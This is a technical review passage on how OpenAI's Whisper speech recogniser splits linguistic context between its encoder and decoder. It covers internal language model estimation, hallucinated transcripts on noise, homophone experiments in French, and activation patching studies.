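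Moving the information is difficult, however. In *Scaffolding Self-Transduction with Alignment Attention Mask for Aligner-Encoder ASR*, Lee and Mimura (2026) trained a similar model with error rates of 3.9% and 6.4%. Its error rate was 11.7% on recordings longer than 17 seconds from the easier test set. When they used a mask to force four attention heads in layer 15 to follow the correct path from sounds to tokens, the overall rates fell to 1.2% and 2.9%. The path comes from the correct transcript and gives the number of tokens to write, so no practical system could match these rates directly. When they used a similar mask only early in training, the rates were 3.5% and 5.9%.

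Whisper's training does not push the encoder to move information this way, because cross-attention can read a word from any encoder position. The rough match between encoder positions and times in the recording therefore results from how OpenAI trained the model and connected the encoder to the decoder, since self-attention could have produced a very different arrangement. A diagonal in an early layer is weak evidence about the encoder's final output, because the Aligner-Encoder also had one and still moved every word to a new position ten layers later.

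## What the decoder writes without usable audio

The experiments on the encoder don't show how much the decoder has learned about text. The most direct test is to give it no speech to transcribe. EllenaR did this with Whisper tiny, and the result is part of her case for calling the decoder alone a "weak" language model. OpenAI trained the decoder only on transcripts paired with audio, so anything it learned about word order came from learning to transcribe.

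### Word pairs, rhymes and topics

EllenaR fed the encoder only padding and added one ordinary token to the decoder's prefix, as if the transcript had begun with that word. She then looked at the 20 highest-scoring tokens for the next position. They reflected common word pairs, so the decoder has learned some *bigram* statistics, or how often one word follows another.

A bigram table is among the simplest language models. After "we had chicken with white", it would predict the next word from "white" alone and couldn't use the earlier words to tell that the sentence is about dinner. EllenaR's prefixes each contained only one text token, so her test could not have detected anything better than bigrams. The word "weak" therefore reflects the test's design as well as the decoder's ability.

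She also compared the vectors that Whisper stores for its tokens. Words with similar meanings had similar vectors, as in text models, but so did words that sound alike. For example, "rug" was close to "lug", "mug" and "tug". Whisper uses the same vectors to score possible next tokens, so these words tend to get similar scores, which makes sense when the sound could be any of them. But the four words also share their last two letters, so spelling could explain the similarity. A pair such as "weight" and "wait", which sound the same but are spelled differently, would be a better test. Similar vectors also don't show how well the decoder predicts the next word.

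The rest of EllenaR's evidence comes from neurons in the first decoder layer, which she labelled the same way as the encoder's. One neuron responded to food (its clips included "cheese", "this salad" and "after dinner"), another to numbers, and another to verbs for moving things, such as "throw" and "knock". This suggests that the decoder represents some word meanings from its first layer on. But the clips contained speech, and these neurons come after the layer's cross-attention, so a neuron might respond to "cheese" because the word is in the prefix or because it is in the audio. A neuron's response to food also doesn't show that the decoder can predict which food comes next.

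### Perplexity and the internal language model

None of these tests puts a number on "weak". The usual measure is *perplexity*, which shows how uncertain a language model is about each token of a text. For a text of S tokens, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} \log P(y_i \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})\right)$$

If a model assigns three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. A model that assigns equal probability to every token in a 4,000-token vocabulary has a perplexity of 4,000. Lower perplexity is better, but values are comparable only for the same text and vocabulary.

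Speech engineers measure the perplexity of decoders because they often want to adapt a recogniser to a new subject, such as medicine, for which they have plenty of text but no recordings. They can train a separate language model on the text and add its scores to the recogniser's, but the recogniser's own probabilities already reflect the word patterns in its training transcripts. Engineers call these patterns the *internal language model*, meaning the distribution over text that the decoder produces without usable audio.

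Meng, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2020), in *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition*, proposed subtracting it. For a candidate transcript Y and audio X, their score is

$$\log P(Y \mid X) + \lambda_{\text{ext}} \log P_{\text{ext}}(Y) - \lambda_{\text{int}} \log P_{\text{int}}(Y)$$

The weights λ control how much the external and internal language models count. Suppose a recogniser gives "rice" twice the probability of "lice" in a recording from a school nurse's office. If its internal language model favours "rice" by 20 to 1, then by Bayes' rule the audio favours "lice" by 10 to 1. An external model trained on nurses' notes might give the two words equal probability. Adding only that model's score leaves "rice" ahead by 2 to 1. Subtracting the internal model's score as well, with both weights set to 1, puts "lice" ahead by 10 to 1.

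Meng and colleagues estimated the decoder's internal language model by replacing the decoder's input from the encoder with zeros. Their encoder-decoder recogniser, trained on 30,000 hours of speech, then had a perplexity of 796.7. This was much better than uniform guessing, which would give 4,000, but far worse than a language model trained on the same transcripts, which had a perplexity of 30.1.

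Its perplexity also fell at the start of training and then rose. Meng and colleagues concluded that the decoder needs the encoder to model language and does not work well alone. The rise could also mean that zeros became less suitable as input as the decoder adapted to real encoder output.

### How the replacement changes the result

A decoder learns to predict text with real encoder output at every step, so every way of removing the audio creates a situation that the decoder rarely or never met in training. In a model like Whisper, one could replace all 1,500 encoder positions with the same vector. Every value in the cross-attention sum would then be the same vector v. Since the attention weights sum to one, the result is v regardless of the weights:

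$$\sum_j a_{ij}\, v = v$$

Cross-attention would thus add the same vector at every step, whatever the prefix. The decoder would become a text-only network, but its predictions would still depend on that vector.

In *Investigating Methods to Improve Language Model Integration for Attention-based Encoder-Decoder ASR Models* (2021), Zeineldeen, Glushko and colleagues compared two fixed replacements, zeros and the average encoder output over the training data. They also trained a small recurrent network to produce a replacement at each step from the preceding tokens, while keeping the recogniser fixed. In *Internal Language Model Estimation Through Explicit Context Vector Learning* (2022), Liu, Ma and colleagues tested a single vector learned by minimising perplexity on training transcripts. Each row of the table gives the perplexities for one recogniser with different replacements.

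| Recogniser | Vocabulary | Zeros | Average encoder output | One learned vector | Small trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeineldeen and colleagues, telephone speech | 534 | 114 | 65 | – | 26 |
| Zeineldeen and colleagues, audiobooks | 10,000 | 741 | 543 | – | 311 |
| Liu and colleagues, recurrent encoder | 7,000 | 387 | – | 266 | 240 |
| Liu and colleagues, Transformer encoder | 7,000 | 6,247 | – | 528 | 460 |
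| Liu and colleagues, Conformer encoder | 7,000 | 3,271 | – | 563 | 477 |

Given zeros in place of the vectors it normally receives, the decoder attached to a Transformer encoder has a perplexity close to the 7,000 of a uniform guess, so it seems to have learned almost nothing about language. Given one learned vector instead, the same decoder has a perplexity 12 times lower. Liu and colleagues traced the difference to the distribution of values in the vectors that the decoder normally receives. These values are spread symmetrically around zero, between −1 and 1, when the encoder is recurrent, but a Transformer or Conformer encoder gives them a wider and less regular distribution, so zeros are a poor substitute.

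Tsunoo, Kashiwagi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Residual Language Model for End-to-end Speech Recognition* that zeros are a reasonable substitute for the encoder output because a normalisation layer probably gives that output a mean of zero. But such a layer also rescales each vector to a roughly standard length, so an all-zero vector is unlike any real one. The researchers warn that the estimate can become unpredictable when the speech differs from the training data.

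Low values in the last column of the table don't necessarily reflect the decoder's own language modeling. Zeineldeen and colleagues also built a decoder that sees only the last three tokens. For audiobooks, its perplexity with zeros was 795, slightly worse than the full decoder's 741. With the small network, its perplexity was 196, better than the full decoder's 311. The small network reads the whole prefix, so it probably did some of the language modeling, even though the researchers kept it small to avoid this.

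EllenaR's padding is a milder intervention than zeros because the encoder really produces those vectors for silence. But silence conflicts with a prefix that already contains a word. The decoder might predict text better from a neutral input, so her test doesn't set an upper limit on its ability.

Nobody appears to have published a perplexity for Whisper's decoder without audio. *Beyond WER* (2025) examines the decoder's predictions with audio and finds that the correct token tends to rank higher in languages with more training data. This could be because the decoder models those languages better, because the encoder represents their sounds better, or both.

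### Adding an external language model

Another way to look for gaps in the decoder's knowledge of text is to add a language model and see whether the transcripts improve. In *Whisper-LM*, de Zuazo, Navas and colleagues (2025) did this for Basque, Galician, Catalan and Spanish. For each language, they trained every size of Whisper further on recordings and built a 5-gram model, which predicts a word from the four before it, from 27 million sentences. During transcription, they added the 5-gram score at word boundaries, with a term for the number of words. They did not subtract an internal language model.

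The table shows how much the 5-gram models reduced the word error rate, as a percentage of the rate after the further training. A negative value means more errors. The second column gives the share of test sentences that also occur in the text used to build the 5-gram model.

| Language and test set | Overlap | Tiny | Medium | Large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque, Common Voice | 79.8% | 37% | 50% | 51% |
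| Basque, AhoMyTTS | 13.4% | 9% | 34% | 30% |
| Basque, OpenSLR-76 | 0.3% | 21% | 22% | 23% |
| Galician, FLEURS | 0% | 14% | −3% | −4% |
| Spanish, FLEURS | 0% | 7% | 1% | −1% |
| Spanish, Multilingual LibriSpeech | 0% | 4% | −9% | −10% |

The largest improvements come from a test set that overlaps heavily with the text, so they are weak evidence about Whisper. The reduction of about a fifth on OpenSLR-76 is more convincing because almost none of its sentences were in the text. De Zuazo and colleagues conclude that Whisper's decoder is not a fully effective language model for languages with little training data. That is plausible, particularly for Basque, where the further training used only 26 hours of speech.

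The pattern has other possible explanations. An external model can correct a word only if the recogniser's prediction is somewhat uncertain, so larger improvements in Basque could also mean that Whisper's predictions are less certain for Basque sounds. The losses for large Whisper models in Spanish may come from giving the 5-gram model too much weight, since the researchers tuned the weights only on Whisper tiny. When they used large language models instead, the improvements were mostly smaller, but results did not get worse on any test set.

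### Text written over noise

Whisper often writes text when a recording contains no speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) gives a common explanation: the decoder can assign high probability to fluent text even with little or no evidence of speech. If so, these hallucinations show how the internal language model behaves under natural conditions.

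In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 clips of environmental sounds, artificial noise and silence. The model wrote words for 40.3% of the clips. "Thank you" made up a quarter of these outputs and "thanks for watching" another tenth. A less frequent output credited the subtitles to the Amara.org community. Barański and colleagues attribute such phrases to the video transcripts in Whisper's training data.

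A general model of English would not rank a subtitle credit among the most likely outputs, so the decoder's predictions reflect its training transcripts. They may also depend on the audio. If many training videos end in music or silence while the transcript reads "thanks for watching", Whisper may have learned to associate the phrase with those sounds. It would then be transcribing silence as its training data did, rather than relying only on patterns in text. Clip length also matters. In a smaller test, Whisper wrote words for 52% of clips cut to one second, 12% at ten seconds and 62% at thirty seconds, and the same sound often produced different text at different lengths.

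Hallucination rates depend on what counts as a hallucination. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, found that large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room tone, but wrote something, if only a full stop, for all of them. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, counted any output as a hallucination and found that large-v3 hallucinated on 99.97% of 8,732 short clips of city noise. For 55.2% of the clips, it wrote just "so".

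Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the decoder's self-attention, which reads the prefix. Each layer has 20 heads, and they appear to have masked the heads with the same number in all layers at once, testing one number at a time. Masking head 1 reduced the hallucination rate by more than 30%, and masking any of seven others also reduced it. Masking any of the remaining twelve raised the rate, but by no more than about three clips, because only about three had produced no output before masking.

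They then masked several heads together and trained heads 1, 6 and 11 on 105 hours of noise paired with empty transcripts. The table shows the effects on hallucination and on the word error rates for the easier and harder LibriSpeech test sets.

| Version of large-v3 | Hallucination rate | Errors, easier set | Errors, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| Heads 1, 6 and 11 masked | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
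| Heads 0, 1, 6 and 11 masked | 28.91% | 15.87% | 21.39% |
| Whole decoder trained on noise, 3 epochs | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |
| Heads 1, 6 and 11 trained on noise, 5 epochs | 15.51% | 2.19% | 4.13% |

These heads are doubtful candidates for the internal language model, because Whisper's most common output is "so" at the start of a transcript, where the prefix contains no earlier words to continue. The heads may have more effect on whether the decoder writes anything at all than on which words it chooses. Head numbers are arbitrary, so head 1 in one layer need not do anything similar to head 1 in the next.

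The trained version is more informative than the masked ones. Its hallucination rate fell by 84 percentage points, while its error rates on speech rose by less than 0.1. Zolkepli reduced word hallucination on room tone from 61.9% to 2.4% by training on noise and on synthetic speech containing the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The model also recovered more of the phrases that were actually spoken, up from 69.8% to 82.7%. Whisper's tendency to produce text from noise can therefore change a great deal with little or no harm to its transcription of speech, so the hallucination rate is a poor measure of how the decoder handles speech.

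### From ability to reliance

Even a perfect measurement of the internal language model would not show how much the decoder relies on it when the audio is clear, because the same model can have more or less influence depending on the audio. Suppose the text before the last word favours "rice" over "lice" by 50 to 1, and Whisper combines text and sound by Bayes' rule. If the speaker says "lice" clearly, the sound might favour "lice" by 1,000 to 1, and the combined odds would be 20 to 1 for "lice". If a slamming door covers the first consonant, the sound might favour "lice" by only 5 to 1, and the combined odds would be 10 to 1 for "rice". In silence, the odds would depend on the text alone.

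Other recognisers provide some evidence that the decoder's knowledge of text influences its output even when audio is present. On telephone speech, Zeineldeen and colleagues got an error rate of 13.5% by adding an external language model, and 13.0% when they also subtracted the internal model using their small trained network. Subtracting it should have helped little if the decoder's knowledge of text had no influence. In a 2026 study, Zeineldeen and colleagues estimated an internal perplexity of 110 for another recogniser. External models with perplexities above about 100 made little difference to its error rate, probably because the internal model was already as good.

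The effect on accuracy can still be small. Without an external language model, the decoder that sees only three previous tokens had an error rate of 14.6% on telephone speech, compared with 13.8% for the full decoder. *DeCRED* (Polok, Kesiraju and colleagues, 2025) instead improved the internal language model, by training intermediate decoder layers to predict the next token. Its perplexity, estimated with zeros, fell by 42% to 58% on ten of eleven test sets. The average error rate fell only from 6.4% to 6.3% on the kinds of speech in the training data, but from 18.2% to 16.2% on other kinds. The researchers caution that the perplexities are approximate. The extra training may also have improved more than the decoder's knowledge of text.

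For Whisper itself, the evidence comes from versions with smaller decoders. *Outlier Reduction with Gated Attention for Improved Post-training Quantization* (2024) cites findings that drastically shrinking the decoder reduces accuracy only slightly, and uses only two decoder layers in its own smaller versions of Whisper. In Zolkepli's tests, large-v3 and large-v3-turbo, which has fewer decoder layers, both had an error rate of 3.5% on clear read speech. On speech mixed with noise, large-v3 did slightly better, at 34.5% against 36.1%. Its extra decoder layers may supply knowledge of text that matters more when words are hard to make out, but they could equally help the decoder extract more from noisy encoder output.

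## Silenced words: whether Whisper takes context from sound or text

In ordinary transcription, Whisper's decoder receives the earlier words of a sentence both as sound, in the encoder output, and as text, in the prefix. For example, when it has to choose between "rice" and "lice", it has the earlier word "chicken" in both forms. Removing only one form can show which one the decoder uses. Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) did this in *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, using French words that sound the same in the singular and the plural. They concluded that encoder-decoder models such as Whisper rely mainly on the decoder to use context. Their experiment is the closest published one to a controlled test of the claim about Whisper's encoder and decoder.

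### Livre and livres

*Elle a perdu les livres* means "she lost the books". *Livre* and *livres* sound identical. Spoken French mostly marks number on articles and pronouns, while written French also marks it on nouns, adjectives and verbs. In this sentence, only *les*, which sounds different from the singular *le*, shows that *livres* needs its final "s". Mohebbi and colleagues call *les* the cue and *livres* the target.

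Information about grammatical number could reach the transcript by three routes. The encoder could carry it from the sound of *les* into the positions for *livres*. The decoder could use cross-attention to read the positions for *les* directly. Or the decoder could read the word *les* that it has just written in the prefix. The encoder supplies linguistic context only in the first case.

The recordings come from the French test set of Common Voice, which has 26 hours of transcribed speech. Mohebbi and colleagues searched it for places where a noun agrees with its determiner (720 examples), a verb with a pronoun (257), or a verb with a noun phrase (23). They excluded words whose plural is audible, such as *œil* and *yeux* ("eye" and "eyes"). They kept only recordings in which all five of their models transcribed both cue and target correctly, which left 1,000 in total.

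In all these examples, Whisper's prefix contains the correct cue, which is the best possible situation for a decoder that relies on text. The results may not hold when Whisper has mistranscribed the cue.

The cue *les* also comes immediately before the target *livres*, and an average word in these recordings lasts 369 milliseconds, or about 19 encoder positions. An encoder whose vectors depended on only half a second of sound on either side could still carry grammatical number from one word to the other. The experiment therefore tests whether the encoder does linguistic processing, but provides little evidence about whether it uses only nearby sound.

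French pronunciation slightly complicates the test. The "s" of *les* is silent before a consonant, but before a vowel it becomes a "z" that runs into the next word. The paper's examples include *les enfants* ("the children") and *ils ignorent* ("they don't know"), where this "z" makes the plural audible at the start of the target. Before a consonant, however, *il* ("he") and *ils* ("they") sound the same, so silencing the pronoun removes no information about number.

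Mohebbi and colleagues tested Whisper base, small and medium, along with two encoder-only models, XLSR-53 and XLSR-1. The encoder-only models have 24 layers, like the encoder of Whisper medium, and output text directly from the encoder's vectors. With no decoder and no prefix, they can get grammatical number right only if the encoder adds the cue to its vectors.

### Three scores for the cue

The first experiment measures how much the cue contributes to the target's vectors in each layer. Let I be the positions of the target word *i*, J the positions of another word *j*, and H the number of heads. The simplest score is the average attention weight from the target to the other word:

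$$S^{\text{attn}}_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{1}{|I||J|H} \sum_{n \in I} \sum_{m \in J} \sum_{h=1}^{H} a^h_{nm}$$

The *attention norm*, which Kobayashi and colleagues introduced for text models, replaces each weight with the length of the vector that the head actually adds:

$$S^{\text{norm}}_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{1}{|I||J|H} \sum_{n \in I} \sum_{m \in J} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \left\lVert a^h_{nm}\, v^h_m\, W^h_O \right\rVert$$

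Here W_O^h is the part of the layer's output matrix that applies to head *h*.

The third score, *Value Zeroing*, sets the value vectors of word *j* to zero in one layer and measures how much the layer's output at the target changes. The same four researchers proposed it for text in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023). It leaves the queries and keys unchanged because removing a word entirely would also change how much attention the other words receive. Since the comparison uses the output of the whole layer, the score includes the effects of the residual connection, the normalisation and the feed-forward network, which the other two scores omit.

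The formula for Value Zeroing in the French study contains a mistake. It averages cos(x̃_n, x̃_n^¬j), where x̃_n is the original output at position *n* and x̃_n^¬j is the output after zeroing word *j*. The cosine is a measure of similarity and equals 1 when zeroing changes nothing, so a word with no influence would get the highest score. The formula should use the cosine distance:

$$S^{\text{VZ}}_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{n \in I} \left[1 - \cos\left(\tilde{x}_n, \tilde{x}_n^{\neg j}\right)\right]$$

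The original paper on text specifies a distance, as does *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024), which applies the method to text with several cue words. Mohebbi's 2025 notebook repeats the formula with the plain cosine, but its code computes the distance, so the mistake is probably only in the notation.

Mohebbi and colleagues then divide each score by the sum of the scores to get each word's share. Suppose zeroing the words of *Elle a perdu les livres* one at a time changes the vectors for *livres* by distances of 0.001, 0.001, 0.002, 0.008 and 0.008. The share of *les* is 0.008 / 0.020, or 40%. With the formula as printed, every word would get about 20%, and *les* would get slightly less than *Elle*.

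A share doesn't show how much mixing takes place. If all five distances were ten times smaller, *les* would still get 40%.

The scores also cover one layer at a time. In Mohebbi's notebook, each layer starts from the vectors of the unaltered run, so a change in one layer never reaches the next. If layer 8 carried grammatical number from *les* to *livres* and the residual connection preserved it from then on, *les* would have a high share only in layer 8. If the information moved first to *perdu* and then to *livres*, the high share in the later layer would go to *perdu*. Number here is either singular or plural, so one transfer in one layer could be enough to convey it.

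In text models, Value Zeroing does better than the alternatives but is far from perfect. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* tested it on BERT with sentences such as "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", where the model had to choose between "do" and "does". When the scores were combined across layers by rollout, their rank correlation with the effect of blanking out each word was 0.26 for Value Zeroing, 0.19 for the attention norm and −0.10 for raw attention.

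### Where the cue appears

In the encoder-only XLSR-53, the cue's share was high in the middle layers, particularly layers 10, 12 and 15. In Whisper medium's encoder, it was not noticeably higher than in a copy of the model with random weights, except for a slight rise in layers 19 to 21 and 23 to 24. The cue contributed strongly in Whisper's decoder, mainly through self-attention to the written word. For example, when the decoder wrote *trouve* ("finds") in *On y trouve un aéroport* ("there is an airport there"), its vector in layer 10 relied notably on the pronoun *on*. Whisper base and small showed the same pattern.

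The attention norm and Value Zeroing largely agreed on this. Raw attention was nearly uniform, so anyone looking only at attention weights would have missed most of the decoder's reliance on the cue. This is another reason to be cautious about maps built from attention weights.

Mohebbi and colleagues next trained probes, which are simple classifiers that test what can be read from a model's internal vectors. Each probe used the target word's vectors from one layer to predict whether the word was singular or plural. If the encoder never brought information about number into the vectors for *livres*, a probe should predict it poorly.

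In the Whisper encoders, the probes became gradually more accurate across layers. In Whisper medium, accuracy jumped at layer 20, where the cue's share also rose. In the encoder-only models, accuracy peaked in the middle layers, notably layer 10, where the cue contributed most. So although Whisper's encoder mixes in the cue less than an encoder-only model does, probes can detect grammatical number in its later layers.

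The probes could have reached this accuracy partly without the cue. Some nouns are usually plural, so a probe that identifies the word can often predict its number, and a trained encoder represents words more clearly than one with random weights. The "z" sound in phrases like *les enfants* would also help. Neither explanation easily accounts for why the jump at layer 20 matches the rise in the cue's share, so at least some of the information probably comes from the cue.

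Probes on the decoders were almost perfect at every model size, but probes on decoders with random weights were also very accurate. The written forms *livre* and *livres* already differ, so a probe only has to recognise the token. The high accuracy is therefore no evidence that the decoder infers grammatical number from context.

The gap in probe accuracy between encoder and decoder narrowed as the models grew. The decoder probes were near the maximum at every size, so grammatical number must have been easier to predict from the encoders of larger models. This trend covers only Whisper base, small and medium, and medium has half as many parameters as large-v3. But it fits with evidence from Glazer and colleagues that the encoder of large-v3 represents aspects of meaning. Conclusions from the three smaller models may understate what the large-v3 encoder does.

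### Removing the cue from the sound or the text

A probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it. Mohebbi and colleagues tested whether the model uses a cue by removing it and measuring how much the probability of the correct target fell. They silenced the cue in the recording, replaced it with an unknown token in the decoder's prefix, or did both. As a control, they silenced the target itself, which should lower any model's confidence.

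| Change | Cue still audible | Cue still in prefix | Whisper's confidence | Encoder-only models' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence the cue | No | Yes | Little change | Large drop |
| Blank the cue | Yes | No | Large drop | Not applicable |
| Silence and blank the cue | No | No | Large drop | Not applicable |

The large drop for encoder-only models could be an artifact of the edit, since cutting out *les* creates an abrupt edge just before *livres* that might damage the start of the target. The same cut had little effect on Whisper, which makes this less likely, though Whisper also had the prefix to help it.

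Silencing the cue shows that Whisper doesn't need the audio of *les* when the word is already in the decoder's text. The result would be the same if the encoder normally carried grammatical number into the positions for *livres*, giving the decoder two sources for the same information. The test alone therefore shows which source the decoder relies on more, but not what the encoder contains.

Blanking the cue in the text is more informative, because the recording still contained *les* and the decoder could have found grammatical number in the encoder positions for either word. Its confidence still fell sharply, and silencing the cue as well produced a similar drop. The decoder apparently made little use of any number information in the encoder output, even when the written cue was gone.

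Whisper's training is a plausible explanation. OpenAI trained the decoder to predict each token from the correct preceding text, so *les* was nearly always available when the decoder had to predict *livres*. Training therefore did little to teach the decoder to use the sound instead. The division of labour would then be partly a result of training rather than evidence of what the encoder can do.

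The blanking test has weaknesses, however. An unknown token in the middle of a sentence is very unlike the text Whisper saw in training, so it could lower confidence by disrupting the decoder generally. Blanking an irrelevant word such as *perdu* would have shown how much of the drop came from this disruption, but Mohebbi and colleagues describe no such control.

Their measure also doesn't compare the two spellings. If the probability of *livres* falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the missing 0.4 might go to *livre*, which would mean the decoder can no longer tell whether the noun is singular or plural. It could also go to unrelated words, which would mean the decoder's prediction of the next word has become less certain in general. The same researchers avoided this problem in their earlier work on BERT by comparing only the correct word and its alternative.

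The results are also averages over the three Whisper models. The probes suggest that larger encoders contain more information about number, so larger models might recover better from a blanked cue, but an average can't show whether they do.

A cleaner version of the experiment would change *les* to *le* in the prefix, leave the recording intact, and compare the odds of *livres* and *livre*. Both prefixes would be normal French, but the edited one would disagree with the recording. If the odds depended only on the prefix, there would be much stronger evidence than there is now that the decoder ignores the spoken cue.

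### When the text cannot supply the cue

Later work with homophones in other languages has mostly examined how text helps. In *HearInContext*, Gao, Tian and Suo (2026) built 3,764 test cases in Mandarin and English by pairing the same synthetic speech with different earlier replies from an assistant. Some replies named the target word and others only hinted at it. Models that accept such context did better with hints than without, and better still when the reply named the word. Training one of them, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, to use hints raised the share of target words it recognised by 11.4 percentage points in both languages, while its error rates on standard tests changed by less than 0.1 points.

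The speech in each pair was identical, both in the target word and around it, so these results confirm that text can determine which homophone a recogniser writes, and that a model can learn to use text more without much change in how it processes sound. For the same reason, they can't show whether the encoder also supplies context.

A cue that comes after the target would be more revealing, because the decoder hasn't written it yet when it chooses the target. In French, *leur livre est tombé* ("their book fell") and *leurs livres sont tombés* ("their books fell") sound the same until the verb. If Whisper writes *leurs livres* correctly while choosing one token at a time, and no earlier sentence shows that the books are plural, it must have used the sound of *sont*.

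Such a sentence could also separate the encoder's contribution from that of cross-attention. Silencing *sont* in the recording would remove the cue from both. Letting the encoder process the intact recording, then overwriting only its positions for *sont*, would keep any information it had already moved to *leurs livres*. If Whisper still wrote the plural after the overwriting but not after the silencing, the encoder would have supplied the context. No one appears to have published this experiment, or a direct replication of the French study, for Whisper.

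The closest evidence about later cues comes from an encoder-only model. In fluent English, the "n" of "lean" can sound like an "m" before "bacon", and listeners usually hear "lean" anyway. *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models* (2024) examined whether wav2vec 2.0 undoes such changes. The model used the following sound, but a preceding sentence that made one word more plausible did not affect it as it affects people. An encoder can thus use later context that is purely phonetic and adjacent to the target. This does not show whether Whisper's encoder uses later grammatical context.

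In speech translation, the speaker's voice can provide a cue that the text often lacks. To translate "I have become a student" into Italian, a model must choose between *diventata* for a woman and *diventato* for a man. In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) studied how encoder-decoder models make this choice when translating English into Spanish, French and Italian. They compared a model with a standard Transformer encoder to models with Conformer encoders.

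When the encoder output was replaced with zeros, the Transformer model's decoder strongly favored masculine forms, averaging 0.74 to 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is neutral. With the audio, the model gave the correct form for 77% to 81% of the feminine words and 91% to 94% of the masculine ones. In the "become" example, the decoder without audio favored *diventato* at 0.85, but the full model favored *diventata* at 0.99. The Conformer models followed their decoders' preferences more closely and got at most half of the feminine words right.

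Conti and colleagues then masked parts of the spectrogram to find which sounds determined the choice. Masking the most important 1% to 20% reversed the gender in 37% to 47% of cases. For the Transformer model, "I" was the most important word in 36% to 46% of these reversals, even though the speaker's voice is audible in every word. The model apparently learned to link a word such as "become" to the person speaking and to take the gender from the sound of "I".

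An encoder-decoder model can base the form of one word on the sound of another when its prefix doesn't determine that form. This weakens any general rule that such models take context only from text, though the models tested were small translation models, not Whisper. The result doesn't show whether the encoder or the decoder makes the link, because masking the spectrogram affects both. The encoder might carry information about the speaker's gender from "I" to "become", or the decoder might attend to "I" when choosing an ending.

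The same choice arises when Whisper transcribes French. *Je suis arrivé* and *je suis arrivée* ("I have arrived") sound identical, and the spelling depends on whether the speaker is a man or a woman. A version of the French study with such sentences would remove the written cue without damaging the prefix.

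## Patching and probing: linguistic information inside the encoder

Silencing or blanking a word shows what Whisper's output depends on, but not what information the encoder has extracted about the sentence. To learn that, researchers have to examine the encoder's vectors directly or change them while the model runs.

### Features for speech sounds

Some of the best evidence for the acoustic reading of the encoder comes from Whisper tiny, where most of the neurons that EllenaR labelled in the third layer responded to particular speech sounds. However, the labels describe only each neuron's strongest responses, and at least two of the neurons also responded more weakly to other sounds.

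She found no recognisable sounds in the first two layers, and she guesses that the neurons there respond to frequency patterns. Her method is also unsuited to finding long-range context, since her clips lasted only two seconds.

Simple probes suggested that the last two layers also represent whether the audio is speech and whether the language is French. An encoder could identify French from its sounds alone, so this is compatible with purely acoustic processing, although the information describes a whole stretch of speech rather than a single sound.

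A neuron may respond to several sounds because the network represents more features than it has neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network meant to separate these features by rewriting each vector as a combination of a few features from a much longer list. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained one for every encoder layer of Whisper small on 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds. Each autoencoder has 6,144 features, of which about 50 are active at a given encoder position.

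They labelled a feature in the last layer with a phoneme if that phoneme accounted for more than half of the positions where the feature was active. On 1,000 test recordings, at least one active feature had the correct label at 92% of positions. This score is lenient because other active features with wrong labels don't lower it. The labels were also limited to phonemes, so a feature that tracked a whole word would get the label of a sound in that word, or no label.

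In another test, Aparin and colleagues deleted features until a classifier could no longer recognise the spoken letter "A". This took 1,152 features, or 19% of the total, and the other vowels remained recognisable until more than 27% were gone. Information about one vowel is therefore spread over hundreds of features, although the features for different vowels are partly separate. They call these tests semantic, but the tests concern pronunciation rather than the meaning of words. The results are good evidence that detailed phonetic information survives to the end of the encoder, but they don't show what other information is there.

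### Patching the "white lice" sentences

The most direct challenge to the acoustic reading is the "white lice" experiment on Whisper large-v3, which Glazer and colleagues published in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026. They used activation patching, which replaces an activation inside the model with one from another recording. If a is the output of some component C, such as an attention block, the patched output is

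$$\tilde{a}_C = (1 - \alpha)\, a_C^{\text{orig}} + \alpha\, a_C^{\text{ref}}$$

Here "orig" is the sentence Whisper got wrong, "ref" is a recording of white noise, and α sets the strength of the patch. At α = 1, the component behaves as if the input were noise.

Such a patch often restored the spoken word. If the encoder processed only acoustics, one would expect the patch to make that word harder to recognise and push Whisper further towards the expected word. Glazer and colleagues concluded that the encoder also represents which words are likely, and that some of the bias towards "rice" starts there.

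They ran the same test on Qwen2-Audio, which combines a Whisper encoder with a large language model. The last three rows of the table are not in their paper but follow from the other rows if the second row counts every sentence that a patch on either side could restore.

| | Whisper large-v3 | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual errors in 700 sentences | 153 | 251 |
| Spoken word restored by some patch | 136 | 176 |
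| Restored by an encoder patch | 130 | 171 |
| Restored by a decoder patch | 126 | 147 |
| Restored from either side | 120 | 142 |
| Restored only from the encoder | 10 | 29 |
| Restored only from the decoder | 6 | 5 |

For Whisper, a patch in either half could fix 120 of the 136 sentences, so the test provides little evidence about which half the bias comes from. Only the other 16 sentences distinguish between the halves, and they split 10 to 6.

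An encoder patch can correct an error even if the encoder isn't biased. Suppose the encoder output correctly favours "lice" by 4 to 1, while the preceding text favours "rice" by 5 to 1. The combined odds are 5 to 4 for "rice", so any patch that multiplies the odds of "lice" by more than 1.25 will correct the error. Noise in the encoder could also garble "chicken", and the decoder would then write a different prefix that favours "rice" less.

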